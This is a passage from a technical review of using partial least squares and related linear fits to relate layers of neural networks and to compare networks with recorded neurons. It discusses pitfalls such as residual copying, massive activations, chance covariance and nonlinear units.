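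In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, Kayal and Dashti (2026) tested seven Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. For each subject, they fitted one linear map of rank 100 to all the steps between layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the variance these maps explained changed with depth.

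| Step | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings to first layer | −0.04 |
| First to second layer | 0.35 |
| Second to third layer | 0.48 |
| Interior, layers 3 to 33 | about 0.99 |
| Last step | 0.73 |

The interior figure agrees with Razzhigaev and colleagues, while the low values at both ends qualify their claim. But the interior blocks all have different weights, so a single map that predicts all of them at 0.99 must mostly capture the copying they have in common. The score also overstates the fit because it compares errors with the full size of the activations rather than with their variance around the mean.

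Kayal and Dashti compared their map with the identity map on five subjects. The mean relative error was 0.190 for the fitted map and 0.245 for the identity map. The square of their ratio is about 0.60, which suggests that the fitted map predicted about 40 per cent of what the blocks added. This estimate is rough because the errors are averages over all depths, and the gain may have come largely from layers near the ends of the network.

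*MLLM-Microscope*, by Mussabayev and Mussabayev (2026), applies the score of Razzhigaev and colleagues to two models that process both images and text, LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion. The paper reports almost perfect linearity for both kinds of token, but the evidence is weak. The text tokens came from 16 science questions and numbered 1,563, while each layer has 4,096 units. With more units than tokens, least squares can generally fit any later layer exactly, even one filled with random numbers.

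The 21,964 image tokens are a better test, although random numbers would still give an R² of about 0.19 on the fitting data. The formula for the score without the residual part subtracts x̃ from ỹ but does not divide the difference by its own size. Since A can absorb the identity map, the formula as printed gives the same value as the ordinary score. The study therefore adds little to what was known about text models.

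Copying is also visible in single units. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed each of the 4,096 units in the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of 1,000 texts. Units' values at successive points correlated at more than 0.8 even in the earliest layers, and the correlations rose with depth. The addition alone can produce these correlations because y = x + f(x) holds along any axis, although they call the continuity unexpected on the grounds that nothing in the architecture makes individual units special. A unit would show a correlation of 0.8 if the block added uncorrelated output with 56 per cent of the unit's variance.

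Residual connections may also change what the blocks learn. *From Alexnet to Transformers* (2023) compares a 20-layer image network trained with and without them. With residual connections, a group of the network's activation functions acted almost linearly on their inputs. The addition in the formula cannot explain this, because the near-linearity is in the activation functions rather than in the stream.

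*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, a 2026 paper on the transformer's MLPs, likewise notes that a layer can look nearly linear even when its MLP is highly nonlinear, because the MLP's output is small. The paper also says this explanation fails for the first layer of Pythia-2.8B, which is consistent with the poor results Kayal and Dashti found at the start of the stream.

### A few directions with most of the variance

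Even without a residual connection, a few units or tokens with extreme activations can determine the first PLS components and make the fit misleading.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component of the stream held between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. If it holds 97 per cent and the block adds little, the first PLS component accounts for at least 99.9 per cent of the sum of squares in C. In a plot of the singular values, it would then look as if a single connection joined the layers.

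The effect on R² is just as large. If a fit reproduces the first principal component exactly, and that component holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. Delisle and Tan found this in sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct each of a layer's activation vectors from a few learned directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the reconstruction explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left unexplained 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component. The same arithmetic applies to the held-out R² of a PLS fit.

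The remaining variance can matter a great deal to the model's predictions. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) describes a test on a network with 768 units per layer, in which eight principal components held 95 per cent of the variance. Keeping only those eight raised the perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 47 to 3,441.

The leading directions' share of the variance depends strongly on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and that one or two components explain 50 to 90 per cent of the variance at the affected depths. In Llama-3-8B, the largest values are only 30 to 40, and explaining the same share takes hundreds of components. However, Delisle and Tan found a dominant component in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of tokens could explain the difference, since almost all of that component's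 variance comes from the first token of each text.

### Standardising, dropping and clipping

The remedy depends on which tokens have the large values. If a unit varies widely across all tokens, standardising is enough, but it makes the components depend on the choice of axes.

Standardising does not solve the problem if the large values occur on only a few tokens. Suppose a unit has a standard deviation of 1 on 999 tokens and a value of 1,000 on one more. That one token accounts for 99.8 per cent of the unit's variance, before and after standardising. If a second unit is unrelated to the first on the 999 ordinary tokens but has the same outlier, the two units have a correlation of 0.999. PLS would combine them into one component because of that single token.

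Dropping the outlier tokens is then more effective, if they are easy to identify. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position in Llama-3.1-8B, the share of the first principal component fell from 97 to 3 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B it remained at 99.7 per cent, so the result needs checking. The fit also no longer describes what the block does to the omitted tokens.

Clipping keeps every token but limits its values. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) clips the five units with the highest variance at three standard deviations. In its sample of models, the largest unit accounted for 9 per cent of the variance on average, and never more than 17 per cent. In the example with 1,000 tokens, the outlier inflates the standard deviation to about 32, so clipping only reduces the outlier to about 96. The outlier would still account for 90 per cent of the variance.

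Another method is to divide each token's activation vector by its length, so that no token can dominate. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) does this before running independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are far from normally distributed. On a million activations from GPT-2 Small, the algorithm converged in 8 of 12 layers with this division and in 2 without it.

Suppose each token's rows x in X and y in Y are divided by their own lengths. Even if Y = XW exactly, the rescaled tables are generally not linearly related, because the ratio of the two lengths varies from token to token. Dividing both x and y by the length of x preserves the linear relation and amounts to giving tokens with large activations less weight in the fit.

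Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the first principal component before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. This reduced the error outside that component by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models they tested. A PLS study could similarly remove the leading principal component from each table and report the relationship between these two components separately. It should not treat them as noise, because earlier work that Delisle and Tan cite traces the large values to early MLPs, whose outputs make certain tokens attract attention.

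Such steps would still be needed if cosine similarity replaced covariance. Cosine similarity gives each token equal weight, and *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) uses it to score linear approximations of the parts of BERT. But a single large unit can dominate it. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), one such unit greatly increased the apparent similarity between languages in two Gemma 3 models but reduced it in a smaller one. The researchers set these units to zero before making comparisons.

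### Fitting the block's output

Using f(x) as the later table removes Σ from the cross-covariance, so the copied input no longer inflates the PLS fit. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) used least squares to fit the outputs of all 36 MLPs in three small language models on text from Wikipedia articles. The R² values below are for held-out tokens.

| Model | Lowest R² | Highest R² |
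|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.22 (ninth block) | 0.996 (third block) |
| Pythia-160m | 0.45 (second block) | 0.99 (last block) |
| llama-160m | 0.37 (sixth block) | 0.98 (fourth block) |

This range is much wider than that of the near-perfect scores for the stream. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function but differ over which blocks are linear, so the differences must come from training. Whipp repeated the measurement on a novel and on a book of mathematical puzzles, and each model's profile across blocks correlated at 0.95 or more with the original, so the pattern is evidently not specific to one kind of text.

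Fitting the block's output does not remove outliers that the block produces. In GPT-2's third block, the overall R² of 0.996 comes almost entirely from one direction in the output. A map of rank one achieves at least 90 per cent of that R², and the median R² for a single unit is 0.16. In the first block of Pythia-160m, by contrast, the overall R² is 0.92, the median is 0.89, and a map needs rank 376 to achieve 90 per cent of the full R². A PLS study should therefore report the median R² over units alongside the overall figure.

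Unequal variances also make linear maps hard to fit. For GPT-2's second block, Whipp obtained an R² of 0.95 from the exact least squares solution but only about 0.25 from a linear layer after 3,000 steps of gradient descent. For a single later unit, k PLS components fit at least as well as k steps of ordinary gradient descent on the whole dataset starting from zero, because both solutions lie in the same Krylov subspace and PLS finds the least squares fit within it. PLS may still need many components when the variances differ this much, so a low R² after a few components does not show that a block is nonlinear.

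Even a full fit to the block's output can be far from the average Jacobian. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026), the two had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 on real activations, compared with 0.98 on synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance.

A fitted map describes a block only on activations like those used to fit it, so it may also stop working when the rest of the network changes. *Variance Is Not Importance* reports on attempts to replace blocks of Mistral 7B with linear maps. Replacing only the last block raised the perplexity by 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raised it by 151, and the R² of the fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60. Errors accumulated in the residual stream, and each replacement also changed the activations that later blocks received.

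### Attention and the other tokens

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) writes each attention step as a function of the whole sequence of vectors, so a token-by-token fit omits part of the input.

If xᵢ is the stream at token i, an attention head that copies information from the previous token adds xᵢ₋₁V, where V is a fixed matrix. This is linear, but a token-by-token fit finds no connection if neighbouring tokens are uncorrelated. If each direction of the stream has a correlation of 0.3 between neighbours, and different directions are uncorrelated, the fit returns 0.3V and explains 9 per cent of the variance in the head's output. The fit then wrongly attributes information from the previous token to the current one.

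If the later table holds the stream and attention adds little to it, this error would barely affect R². In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that attention changed the stream less than the MLPs did. Yom Din and colleagues replaced individual parts of a transformer with token-by-token linear maps and found that replacing attention reduced prediction accuracy the least. This may be partly because a token's activations already contain information about its context, so some of attention's output can be predicted from them. It doesn't mean that attention works on each token separately.

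The omission probably matters more in some layers than others. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text it took to activate their components. In early layers a component typically depended on the current token or its close neighbours, while in deeper layers it depended on more of the context.

Adding the previous token's activations to the earlier table would recover the head in the example but double the number of columns. It would not work for attention in general, because the weights that attention gives to other tokens depend on the text. The output would therefore not be a linear function of the table, even if the table contained the whole context.

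The simplest way to avoid the problem is to fit only the MLP, using the stream after attention as the earlier table and the MLP's output as the later one. The earlier table then contains the MLP's entire input, so any error in the full least squares fit comes from nonlinearity or from having too few tokens to estimate the map.

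## Testing the components, and what studies with PLS have found

PLS returns paired components for any two tables with the same number of rows, even if both contain random numbers. Before interpreting the components of two layers, a researcher needs to check whether they predict the later layer on new inputs, whether their covariance is larger than chance would produce, and whether another sample would give the same directions. In a neural network, the researcher can also test the components more directly by changing the earlier layer's activations and recording the effect on the later layer.

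### Fitting on some inputs and predicting others

Researchers can start by dividing the inputs into three parts: one for fitting the components, one for choosing how many to keep, and one for the final measurement. For a language model, each text should go entirely into one part. Tokens from the same text often have similar activations, so splitting by token would put near-copies of the test data into the fitting data.

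With Bₖ for the fitted map with k components, the held-out R² is

R²(k) = 1 − ‖Y′ − X′Bₖ‖²/‖Y′‖²,

where X′ and Y′ contain new inputs, centred with the column means of the fitting data. The value is negative if the map predicts worse than those means do.

The whole curve of R²(k) is more informative than its highest point. If a single matrix multiplication separates the layers and the fitting inputs vary in every direction of the earlier layer, then B equals W once PLS includes every component, and the curve reaches 1. If the curve rises and then falls, the last components have begun to fit peculiarities of the sample, and the later layer also depends on something no linear map of X can capture, such as a nonlinearity or other tokens.

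When the curve levels off, further components predict little extra variance, but the coefficients can still be wrong, as they were for the two units with a correlation of 0.9. For successive points of the residual stream, the block's output is a better choice for the later table than the stream itself, because the curve would otherwise mostly reflect activations copied from the earlier point.

The third part of the data matters because the highest of several R² values is usually highest partly by luck. When inputs are scarce, the researcher can make better use of them with cross-validation, repeating the fit several times and holding out a different part each time.

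### Why one component can use many degrees of freedom

Counting each component as one parameter underestimates how closely a PLS model can follow the data.

Krämer and Sugiyama (2011), in *The Degrees of Freedom of Partial Least Squares Regression*, study fits to a single later unit y. They define the degrees of freedom as the expected value of

∂ŷ₁/∂y₁ + ∂ŷ₂/∂y₂ + …,

with one term per input. Each term measures how far the fitted value ŷ moves when the observed value for the same input moves slightly. Ordinary least squares on p earlier units has p degrees of freedom, plus one for the intercept. Regression on the first k principal components has k + 1, because y plays no part in choosing those components. In PLS, a change in y also turns the directions themselves, so the fit can follow y more closely.

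For one component, they derive the estimate

3 + (gᵀg/gᵀΣg) · (tr Σ − 2gᵀΣ²g/gᵀΣg),

where g again contains the covariances of the earlier units with y, and tr Σ is the total variance of the earlier layer. If the earlier layer has 100 uncorrelated units with a variance of one, every product in the formula reduces to gᵀg, and the result is 3 + (100 − 2) = 101. One component therefore has as many degrees of freedom as least squares on all 100 units. This is as it should be, since with equal variances one component already gives the least squares fit.

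The effect on R² can be large. Suppose y is pure noise, and the 100 units are exactly uncorrelated with equal variances over 1,000 inputs. One component then explains about 10 per cent of the variance of y on those inputs, whereas a single fixed predictor would explain about 0.1 per cent.

Correlation between units reduces the degrees of freedom. If the first PLS direction coincides with a principal component that holds 97 per cent of the variance, as in the layers with massive activations, the formula gives about 2.03. Krämer and Sugiyama prove that when no principal component holds more than half of a layer's variance, one PLS component has at least 1 + 1/m degrees of freedom, where m is the largest share of the variance held by any principal component. If that share is 10 per cent, the minimum is 11.

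Krämer and Sugiyama also compared methods on an ozone dataset with 12 predictors, using 50 examples for fitting and 153 for testing. PLS had at least 4 degrees of freedom with one component and more than 10 with three, out of a possible 13. Cross-validation selected fewer components for PLS than for principal component regression, but the PLS models had more degrees of freedom. At equal degrees of freedom, the advantage of PLS over principal component regression on the fitting data almost disappeared, and PLS, principal component regression and ridge regression predicted the test data about equally well. A small number of PLS components is therefore weak evidence that the relation between two layers is simple.

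These formulas assume independent noise in y. In a network, the residual of a linear map comes from nonlinearity and missing inputs, and it is rarely independent of X. The formulas also cover only one later unit. With many later units, PLS chooses each direction once for all of them, which probably lowers the effective number of parameters per unit, but a rank-one map between two layers of 4,096 units still has 8,191 free parameters. Held-out R² avoids the problem because it can be computed without counting parameters.

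### Covariance that arises by chance

The singular values of C are never negative, so sampling noise tends to inflate them. For example, if two unrelated layers each have 100 uncorrelated units with variance one, the true covariances are all zero, and with 10,000 inputs a typical entry of C is only about 0.01 in size. But PLS chooses 200 coefficients to maximize the covariance, so these small errors add up, and the first singular value is about 0.2.

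A permutation test shows how large the singular values become by chance. The researcher shuffles the rows of one table, so that each row of X meets the wrong row of Y, and computes the first singular value again. Shuffling leaves the variances and correlations within each layer intact and removes only the link between the layers. After many shuffles, the p-value is

(1 + number of shuffles with s₁ at least as large as the original)/(1 + number of shuffles),

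so 999 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.001. To test the second component, the researcher repeats the procedure on the deflated tables.

The example with y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 3x₂ has only four inputs, so we can go through all 24 orderings of them. The original value of s₁ was 4.

| First singular value | Number of orderings |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 8 |

Sixteen of the 24 orderings give a value of at least 4, so the p-value is 0.67, even though the later layer is an exact linear function of the earlier one. Some orderings give 6 because they line up x₁ with y₂, the units with the most variance in their respective layers. Four inputs are far too few for the test. The example also shows that the size of a singular value means little unless it is compared with the values that the same two layers produce by chance.

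With language models, shuffling single tokens makes the test too lenient, because neighbouring tokens resemble each other and the effective number of inputs is smaller than the number of rows. Shuffling whole texts of equal length preserves this dependence. Outliers still need a separate check, because a single token with huge activations in both layers can produce a tiny p-value, since almost every shuffle separates its row in one layer from its row in the other.

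People normally use a permutation test to find out whether two sets of measurements are related at all, but here the architecture already guarantees that the earlier layer feeds the later one. A significant result means that the sample was large enough to detect a component, but it doesn't establish a connection between particular units.

### Measuring the covariance on new inputs

Cross-validation can remove the upward bias from the singular values as well as from R². The researcher finds the directions w and c on the fitting inputs and then computes

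wᵀC′c,

where C′ is the cross-covariance matrix of new inputs. If the two layers have nothing in common along these directions, the result is as likely to be negative as positive and averages zero. In the example with two unrelated layers, the first component's covariance would fall from about 0.2 to within a few hundredths of zero on another 10,000 inputs.

*Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) applies this method to brain scans. Each participant viewed about 10,000 photographs, most of them several times, while a scanner measured activity in thousands of small volumes of the brain. The researchers paired responses to the same photographs, either from two viewings by one person or from two people. They used part of the photographs to find paired directions, in effect by PLS-SVD, and the rest to measure the covariance along these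 directions.

They also shuffled the labels of the held-out photographs 5,000 times. The shuffled covariances averaged zero, and the real covariances were about ten times the upper limits of the shuffled ones over a wide range of components. This kind of shuffle takes little computation because the directions stay fixed and only the held-out scores are reordered. Shuffling before the fit would require a new singular value decomposition each time, which is slow for layers with thousands of units.

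The shared covariance was detectable across nearly four orders of magnitude of component rank within one person, and across a little over two between two people, for whom only 766 photographs were available. To detect it across these ranges, Gauthaman and colleagues averaged over groups of neighbouring components, with wider groups at higher ranks. Their result therefore shows that a group of late components carries shared signal, but doesn't identify the individual directions. Likewise, hundreds of weak components between two network layers may together carry real shared signal, although none is reliable enough to interpret on its own.

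The viewings were repeated to separate the brain's response from measurement noise. A network that computes the same activations every time for a given input doesn't need repeats, but the components still have to be tested on new inputs.

### Whether the directions are stable

A component can have a large and reproducible covariance even though its directions change from sample to sample. To check for this, the researcher draws texts at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, fits PLS again, and repeats the process a few hundred times. For each component, the absolute value of wᵀw′ measures how closely the new direction w′ agrees with the original direction w, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The absolute value is necessary because the sign of a direction is arbitrary.

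Components with similar singular values are the most likely to be unstable. For example, if the true cross-covariance matrix of two layers with two units each is diagonal, and sampling error adds 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries, the first direction turns further the closer the two singular values are.

| True singular values | Rotation of the first direction | Agreement with the true direction |
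|---|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | 5.7° | 0.995 |
| 4 and 3.9 | 31.7° | 0.85 |

In the second case, the singular values barely change, to 4.06 and 3.84, so they don't show that the directions have changed. In a wider layer with such a tie, the two directions would mix but the plane containing them would stay nearly the same, so it is better to compare planes than single directions. If the columns of W*₁ and W*₂ contain the first k directions from two samples, the singular values of W*₁ᵀW*₂ are all 1 when the two sets span the same space, even if the directions within it have mixed.

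Finding the same connection in different samples is not evidence that it is correct. In the example with the correlation of 0.9, every large enough sample gives the false connection from x₂.

### Removing a component from the network

To test component k, the researcher runs the network on an input x, computes the score tₖ = xrₖ, and replaces the earlier layer's activations with

x − tₖpₖᵀ.

This sets the score to zero, its mean over the fitting inputs, without changing the other scores. The network then computes the later layer from the altered activations, and the fitted map predicts that the later layer will change by −tₖqₖ. If the later layer changes mostly in another direction, or by a very different amount, the component describes the network's computation poorly. Removing a random direction with the same variance gives a baseline, because almost any change to the earlier layer affects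 the later one.

In a linear layer, every component passes this test, even one that gives weight to an unconnected unit, as the first component does in the example where y copies x₁. Anyone who interprets the coefficients of individual units should therefore intervene on individual units too.

The residual stream copies activations forward, so removing pₖ from the earlier point also removes it from the later one. The informative measurement is therefore the change in the block's output.

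Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, give an example of a successful intervention, although they used PLS only as a check. To study how language models keep track of which object belongs to which box, they gave models lists of seven objects in seven boxes and had them complete a sentence about what one of the boxes contained. They used PLS to relate the activations at the box's name to the box's place in the list, which is a label rather than another layer.

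The first PLS direction predicted the place in the list almost perfectly, and so did the first principal component, which PCA found without using the places. The two may have agreed only because the lists shared one template, making place the largest source of variation. PLS and PCA agree whenever one source dominates both the variance and the covariance. More varied text would be a harder test.

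The interventions used directions from PCA and, in a second version, independent component analysis, but not PLS. Dai and colleagues moved the activations for the first box in steps along the first principal component in the eighth layer of Llama2-7B. In one list, Box Z contained the coffee, and the next objects were a stone, a map and a coat. The model completed the sentence with "stone" after one step and "map" after two. After three steps it still gave "map" instead of "coat". Dai and colleagues attribute this to each position in the list occupying a range of values rather than a single point.

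The formula as printed also amplifies the activations' existing components along the chosen directions, so even the zero-step baseline changes the activations. But a second method, which added only the average difference between two places in the list, gave similar results. Adding filler words at the start of the text shifted every token's position but hardly affected the score, so the direction tracks the order of the boxes rather than their absolute position.

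The experiment shows that a direction found by a linear method can control a model's output. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found the mechanism that produces this direction or the one that uses it. PLS between adjacent layers might help find the mechanism that produces it by identifying the directions in the previous layer that predict it, but this would take a further experiment.

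### From network layers to recorded neurons

No published study appears to fit PLS between two layers of the same artificial network. The nearest analysis may be by Gauthaman and colleagues, who also applied their cross-validated method to successive regions of one person's visual cortex, from V1 to V4. Neighbouring regions shared more covariance than distant ones, as expected from a chain of processing stages. But the method treats the two regions alike, so it cannot show which drives the other, and nobody has a full wiring diagram to check the directions against.

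PLS is used much more often to predict brain activity from a network layer than to predict one layer from another. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, describe Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict the activity of neurons in monkeys. The monkeys saw 2,560 images, each showing one object on an unrelated natural background, while electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing.

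For each layer of a network, the procedure reduces the activations to 1,000 principal components. It then fits PLS with 25 components to one biological neuron at a time, using 90 per cent of the images, and predicts the neuron's response to the other 10 per cent. It does this ten times. A brain region's score is the median correlation between predicted and actual responses across its neurons, and most networks receive the score of their best layer.

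Unlike PLS between layers, this design has a single column in the later table for each fit, so there are no directions on the later side to interpret. It also uses 25 components for every layer and neuron, which makes scores easier to compare but means that 25 is not an estimate of how many patterns a layer shares with the brain.

At the time, the network with the highest overall score was CORnet-S, which Kubilius and colleagues had designed with four areas, three of them recurrent, to match the anatomy of the visual system. They took its success as support for recurrence. But very different networks get similar scores. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) later used the Brain-Score framework to compare networks that included both transformers and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The standard deviations between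 networks were only 0.021 in V2, 0.023 in V4 and 0.016 in IT. The scores differed more clearly only in V1, where the best three networks belonged to a family designed to imitate V1.

A network that classifies images more accurately does not necessarily predict neurons better either. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, applied the same PLS procedure to 135 networks and recordings from two monkeys. Among networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the more accurate ones tended to predict IT neurons less well. Maps of the responses across each image suggested a reason that the score alone could not have shown. The neurons responded strongly to faces and objects, while the best-fitting units of several accurate networks responded to the background.

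The 25-component procedure is still in use. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) applied it in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* to 102 neurons in V1 and 103 in V2, with 450 images, and to 211 neurons in V4, with 480 images. They warn that regressing thousands of model units onto each biological neuron risks overfitting and offers little insight into biology. As a partial safeguard, they repeated the comparison with fewer model units, and their network still outperformed the alternatives.

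### PLS and ridge regression on the same layers

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, compared Brain-Score's version of PLS with ridge regression for predicting the responses of neurons in V1, V2, V4 and IT from 516 layers of 32 networks. When they scored both methods by the squared correlation on held-out images, the scores correlated strongly in every region. When they scored ridge regression by its squared error instead, the agreement was only moderate, so the choice of score seems to have mattered more than the choice of regression method.

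The ridge penalty was 10⁻¹⁴, so small that ridge regression gave practically the least squares solution, which PLS also reaches when it includes every component. The experiment therefore nearly compared PLS with 25 components to PLS with all of them, and using only 25 hardly changed which layers predicted best.

That result is a reason to trust the predictions but not the coefficients, because two fits can rank the same layers in the same order and still imply different connections.

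Canatar and colleagues used ridge regression because its expected error has a known formula, which splits the error into one part for each principal component of the network layer. Each part is the share of the neurons' variance along that component, multiplied by the fraction that remains unlearned after a given number of images. This fraction shrinks faster for components with more variance. The predicted errors agreed closely with the measured ones (R² of 0.97 in V4 and IT, and 0.9 in V1 and V2).

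The same reasoning implies that a connection between two network layers takes more inputs to learn if it lies along a low-variance direction, even without noise. The breakdown also shows differences that the total error hides, since many layers had nearly the same total, but in some the error came from a few principal components and in others from many.

### A known network in place of the brain

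None of these studies can show whether a good fit identifies the right mechanism, because no one knows the brain's mechanism in enough detail. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the brain with artificial networks. They recorded up to 3,000 units from each layer of a target network, treated them as neurons, and tried to identify the target's architecture from how well other networks predicted those units. If the method works, the best predictor should be a network with the same architecture.

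They used six networks, each with a different design:

- AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18, which are convolutional;
- CORnet-S, which is recurrent;
- ViT-B/32, a transformer;
- MLP-Mixer-B/16, which alternates between mixing information across image patches and across features.

The conditions were unrealistically favourable. The activations had no noise, and the candidates always included the correct architecture, trained on the same images from a different random start. For MLP-Mixer, that candidate even had the same weights as the target.

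The fits used ridge regression rather than PLS. The researchers compressed each candidate layer by random projection, chose the penalty by cross-validation, and predicted each target unit's response to held-out images. These images came from a set of 3,200 showing synthetic objects. A candidate's score for a target layer was the median correlation across that layer's units, using the candidate's best layer.

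The correct architecture had the highest score for most target layers, but not for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. Someone relying on the scores would have concluded that some layers of ResNet18 came from CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that ResNet18 lacks. For other layers, the correct architecture scored highest, but not by a statistically significant margin. With linear CKA, the correct architecture scored highest for all the targets tested, though some wrong candidates scored nearly as high.

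The choice of images also mattered. Han and colleagues measured how well the scores singled out the correct architecture by

(score of the correct architecture − mean score of the others)/(their sum).

For example, if the correct network scored 0.8 and the others averaged 0.6, the value would be 0.14. Photographs and synthetic objects gave higher values than textures and noise for every target, and later layers gave higher values than earlier ones. Photographs from the web worked at least as well as those from the networks' own training set. A study of two layers should therefore use varied, natural inputs, but they need not come from the training data.

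A second experiment excluded the target's exact architecture from the candidates, which is closer to how researchers draw conclusions in practice. Twelve convolutional networks and 14 transformers predicted the layers of two convolutional targets and one transformer target. The table shows the number of target layers for which the two classes of candidate did not differ significantly.

| Target | Type | Ridge regression | Linear CKA |
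|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Convolutional | 3 | 1 |
| ResNet34 | Convolutional | 6 | 7 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 1 | 7 |

Scores also varied so much within each class that a researcher with only a few candidates could easily have chosen the wrong one.

These results probably extend to PLS predictions, because PLS and ridge regression agreed closely in the comparison by Canatar and colleagues. They are only indirect evidence about PLS between adjacent layers. Han and colleagues compared whole architectures by their scores and never examined the fitted coefficients, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a linear fit recovers the weights between two layers. It does show that held-out prediction can fail to distinguish a recurrent network from one without recurrence, a much coarser difference than that between two sets of weights.

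Two adjacent layers allow a stricter version of the test because W is known. A researcher could fit PLS across a single matrix multiplication and compute the cosine similarity between the fitted map and W for each number of components. Weight matrices of the same shape from other layers would serve as the wrong candidates. In the example that introduced C, the one-component map explains 82 per cent of the later layer's variance, but its cosine similarity with the trained weights is only 0.46. With two components, the map explains all the variance and the cosine similarity is 1. Plotting both measures against the number of components for a real layer would show how much better the map predicts the later layer than it recovers the weights.

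## What is lost when the mapping is strongly nonlinear

A linear fit describes a curved relation by a single slope, which is a fair summary when the curve is gentle. But if the later activation rises with the earlier one on some inputs and falls on others, the slope can be zero even though the earlier layer completely determines the later one. Adding components doesn't solve this, because PLS with every component is the least squares fit, which is still linear.

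### From a ReLU to an absolute value

Let x be a unit in the earlier layer, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a later unit compute y = max(0, x). The covariance of x and y is 0.5, so the fitted line has a slope of 0.5 and its predictions have a variance of 0.25. The variance of y is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.34, so the fit explains 73 per cent of it.

The other 27 per cent has a simple form, because

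max(0, x) = x/2 + |x|/2.

ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. When x is distributed symmetrically around zero, a linear fit captures x/2 but none of the variation in |x|/2. For every positive x there is an equally likely negative x with the same absolute value, so the covariance of x with |x| is zero.

If a later unit computes y = |x|, the linear fit therefore explains nothing, although x determines y exactly. A network can compute this function with two hidden ReLU units and a sum:

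|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

PLS finds a connection from x to each hidden unit, with covariances of 0.5 and −0.5, and the fit explains 73 per cent of the hidden layer's variance. From the hidden layer to y, PLS recovers both weights of 1 with a single component and explains all the variance. But multiplying the two fitted maps gives a slope from x to y of 0.5 · 1 − 0.5 · 1 = 0, the same as fitting y to x directly.

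Suppose x is distributed symmetrically about zero and two hidden units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Their difference is x, and their sum is |x|. The fit from the input captures only the difference, but the output depends only on the sum, and the two are uncorrelated. So a researcher cannot trace a connection through several layers by multiplying fitted maps, even if each map fits well. The boundary detectors in InceptionV1 caused the same problem for products of trained weights.

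The cancellation is exact only when the inputs are symmetric about zero. If x had a mean of 1 instead of 0, the fitted slope for |x| would be 0.68 and the fit would explain 73 per cent of the variance. The connection would then look strong even though the network had not changed.

### A unit that multiplies two others

Llama models and many other current language models have gated MLPs, in which each hidden unit multiplies two numbers that the layer computes from its input. The simplest gate is y = x₁x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero, the covariance of x₁ with y is the mean of x₁²x₂, which equals the mean of x₁² times the mean of x₂, and so is zero. The covariance of x₂ with y is zero for the same reason.

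Now let x₂ have mean m, with both variances still equal to one. Centring the table for PLS doesn't remove m from the computation, because the network multiplies the original activations. The gate can be split into two parts:

y = m·x₁ + (x₂ − m)·x₁.

Suppose y = x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent units with means 0 and m. Then y = mx₁ + x₁(x₂ − m). The first term is linear in x₁, and the second is uncorrelated with both units. PLS therefore reports a connection of strength m from x₁ and none from x₂, even though the effect of x₁ on y is x₂, which varies from input to input.

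| Mean of x₂ | Fitted connection from x₁ | Variance explained | Inputs on which the true connection is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 3 | 90% | 0.1% |

The true strength of the connection averages 2, but it is below 1 or above 3 on about a third of the inputs. The fit does not show that x₂ controls this strength, even though its R² of 0.80 might satisfy most researchers.

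### Missed, averaged and rare connections

PLS misses a connection when its positive and negative effects cancel, as with |x| or a gate whose inputs have mean zero. When the strength of a connection depends on context but the effects don't cancel, as with a gate whose mean is not zero, PLS gives the average strength. This average is correct, but it can mislead readers by describing a connection that exists on hardly any input.

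PLS can also rank a rarely active unit too low because, by Stein's lemma, the unit's covariances shrink as it fires on a smaller share of inputs. The fit gets worse as well. The table gives the results for y = max(0, x + b).

| Constant b | Inputs on which the unit fires | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 94% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| −1 | 16% | 37% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 9% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

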